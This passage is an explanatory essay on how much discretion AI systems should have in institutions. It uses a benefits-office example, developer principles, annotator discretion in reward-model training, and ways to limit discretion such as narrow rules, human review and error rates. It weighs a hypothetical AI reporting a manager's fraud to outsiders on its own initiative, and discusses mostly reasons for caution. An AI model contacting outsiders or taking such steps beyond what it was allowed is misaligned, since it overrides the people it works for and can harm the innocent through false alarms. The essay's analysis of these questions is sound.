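OpenAI's general principles leave little room for a model to do this on its own initiative. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow the ranking of instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. In the benefits office, these principles would let the AI refuse an illegal request but would not give it a general mandate to investigate or report the manager. Anthropic's preference for judgment does not imply such a mandate either, because a developer can leave many choices to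 a model and still forbid it to contact outsiders.

Apart from any question of blame, false alarms are a good reason for caution about letting AI use discretion. Suppose an AI handles a million office tasks, 100 of which involve serious fraud. If it detects 90 of these and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the honest cases, or about 1,000, only about one report in 12 will be correct. These figures are invented, but any system that looks for something rare has this problem, and the few documents an AI sees may not include the innocent explanation for a strange payment.

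Fear of blame could make a developer even more cautious about letting an AI report wrongdoing. A false report has an identifiable victim and is clearly the AI's doing, whereas a fraud that the AI leaves unreported is mainly the fraudster's fault. A developer that wanted to avoid blame might therefore forbid reporting even if it would prevent more harm than it caused.

The idea that concern about blame explains any developer's rules is only an inference. OpenAI comes closest to stating it, because one of the three goals in the *Model Spec* is to protect the company "from legal and reputational harm". But OpenAI does not tie that goal to reporting wrongdoing, and it justifies limiting models' judgment by citing human control, predictability and disagreement over values. The reasons The Decoder reports for Anthropic's approach concern how well Claude handles new situations.

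An AI could instead raise its suspicion with someone inside the organization who has more information and could check it before anyone contacts the authorities. This fails if that person is committing the fraud, so the organization would need to choose a recipient who is independent of the managers the AI works for.

### How vague principles leave choices open

A developer can write down principles and still leave much of the decision to someone else. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens when language models are trained. Developers often ask annotators, who may be people or other AI models, which of two answers is better, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. The annotators have discretion when the developer's principles conflict or do not favor either answer.

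Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is tired and cannot concentrate. The developer wants answers to be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making patients anxious. Listing depression, diabetes and a brain tumor as possible causes may be accurate but frighten her, and reassuring her that she is fine may be inaccurate. The annotator has to decide which of these three sensible principles matters most.

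The usual training method then reduces this choice to a score. A separate model, called a reward model, gives each answer a number r, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If the first answer scores one point higher, it has about a 73% chance of winning. The score records which answer is likely to win but not whether it won for being accurate or reassuring, so it can't later be used to find out why the model gave frightening advice.

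Buyl and colleagues compare annotators with judges, because both have to weigh principles against each other. Judges' decisions build up gradually as precedents that others can review and correct, while a model can repeat an annotator's choice across millions of conversations at once. In two widely used sets of training data, the researchers found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. They also found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet prioritized principles differently from the annotators. Those models are old, so the result may not hold for current ones, but developers who rely on broad principles still have to decide how to rank them.

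This makes blame harder to assign, because when a model wrongly makes an exception, the cause could be the principle, the annotators' ranking of it, the training or the office's instructions. Before giving an AI discretion, an organization that wants clear accountability should test which principle the AI follows when two conflict, and record the result.

### Ways to limit discretion

**Narrow rules** make an AI's decisions easier to predict and audit, and they keep responsibility with the people who wrote the rules. But nobody can foresee every case, so the woman in the hospital loses her benefits. Rules also move discretion instead of eliminating it. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI tends to redistribute discretion within an institution. At the benefits office, the official who sets the deadline makes one choice for thousands of applicants whose cases caseworkers used to decide separately.

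Human approval was the most popular arrangement in Bigman and Gray's survey about surgery, but its popularity does not show that it improves decisions. Reviewing 10,000 applications for 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. Allowing one minute each would save money but risk turning the reviewer into a moral crumple zone, who takes the blame without having had a real chance to catch the error. Reviewers might also replace some of the AI's correct decisions with wrong ones, since the staff in the worked example make twice as many errors as the AI. Requiring approval only for refusals and unusual exceptions would give reviewers more time for each case, but they would miss errors in decisions that looked routine.

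**Discretion in low-stakes or reversible matters** would let the AI accept a late document but not cut off someone's payments. OpenAI's guidance for autonomous tasks similarly favors actions that are reversible by a person and proportionate to the goal. But a decision that can be formally reversed can still do lasting damage. An applicant may win an appeal after losing her apartment, or never appeal because she does not know she can. Small errors also add up when an AI repeats them across thousands of cases.

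**Published error rates** address the problem in the worked example most directly, because they show people that the AI makes fewer mistakes than the staff. They should appear next to the staff's error rate, since Bigman and Gray found that a machine's higher success rate persuaded people who compared it directly with a human, but not people who rated the machine alone. The machine's advantage in that comparison was 20 percentage points, and a smaller advantage might persuade fewer people. An average can also hide a high error rate for one group, and an organization that measures its own errors has an incentive to define them generously. Error rates are least useful for the decisions that require the most discretion. An auditor can check whether an application arrived on time, but two careful officials may disagree about whether a hospital stay justifies an exception.
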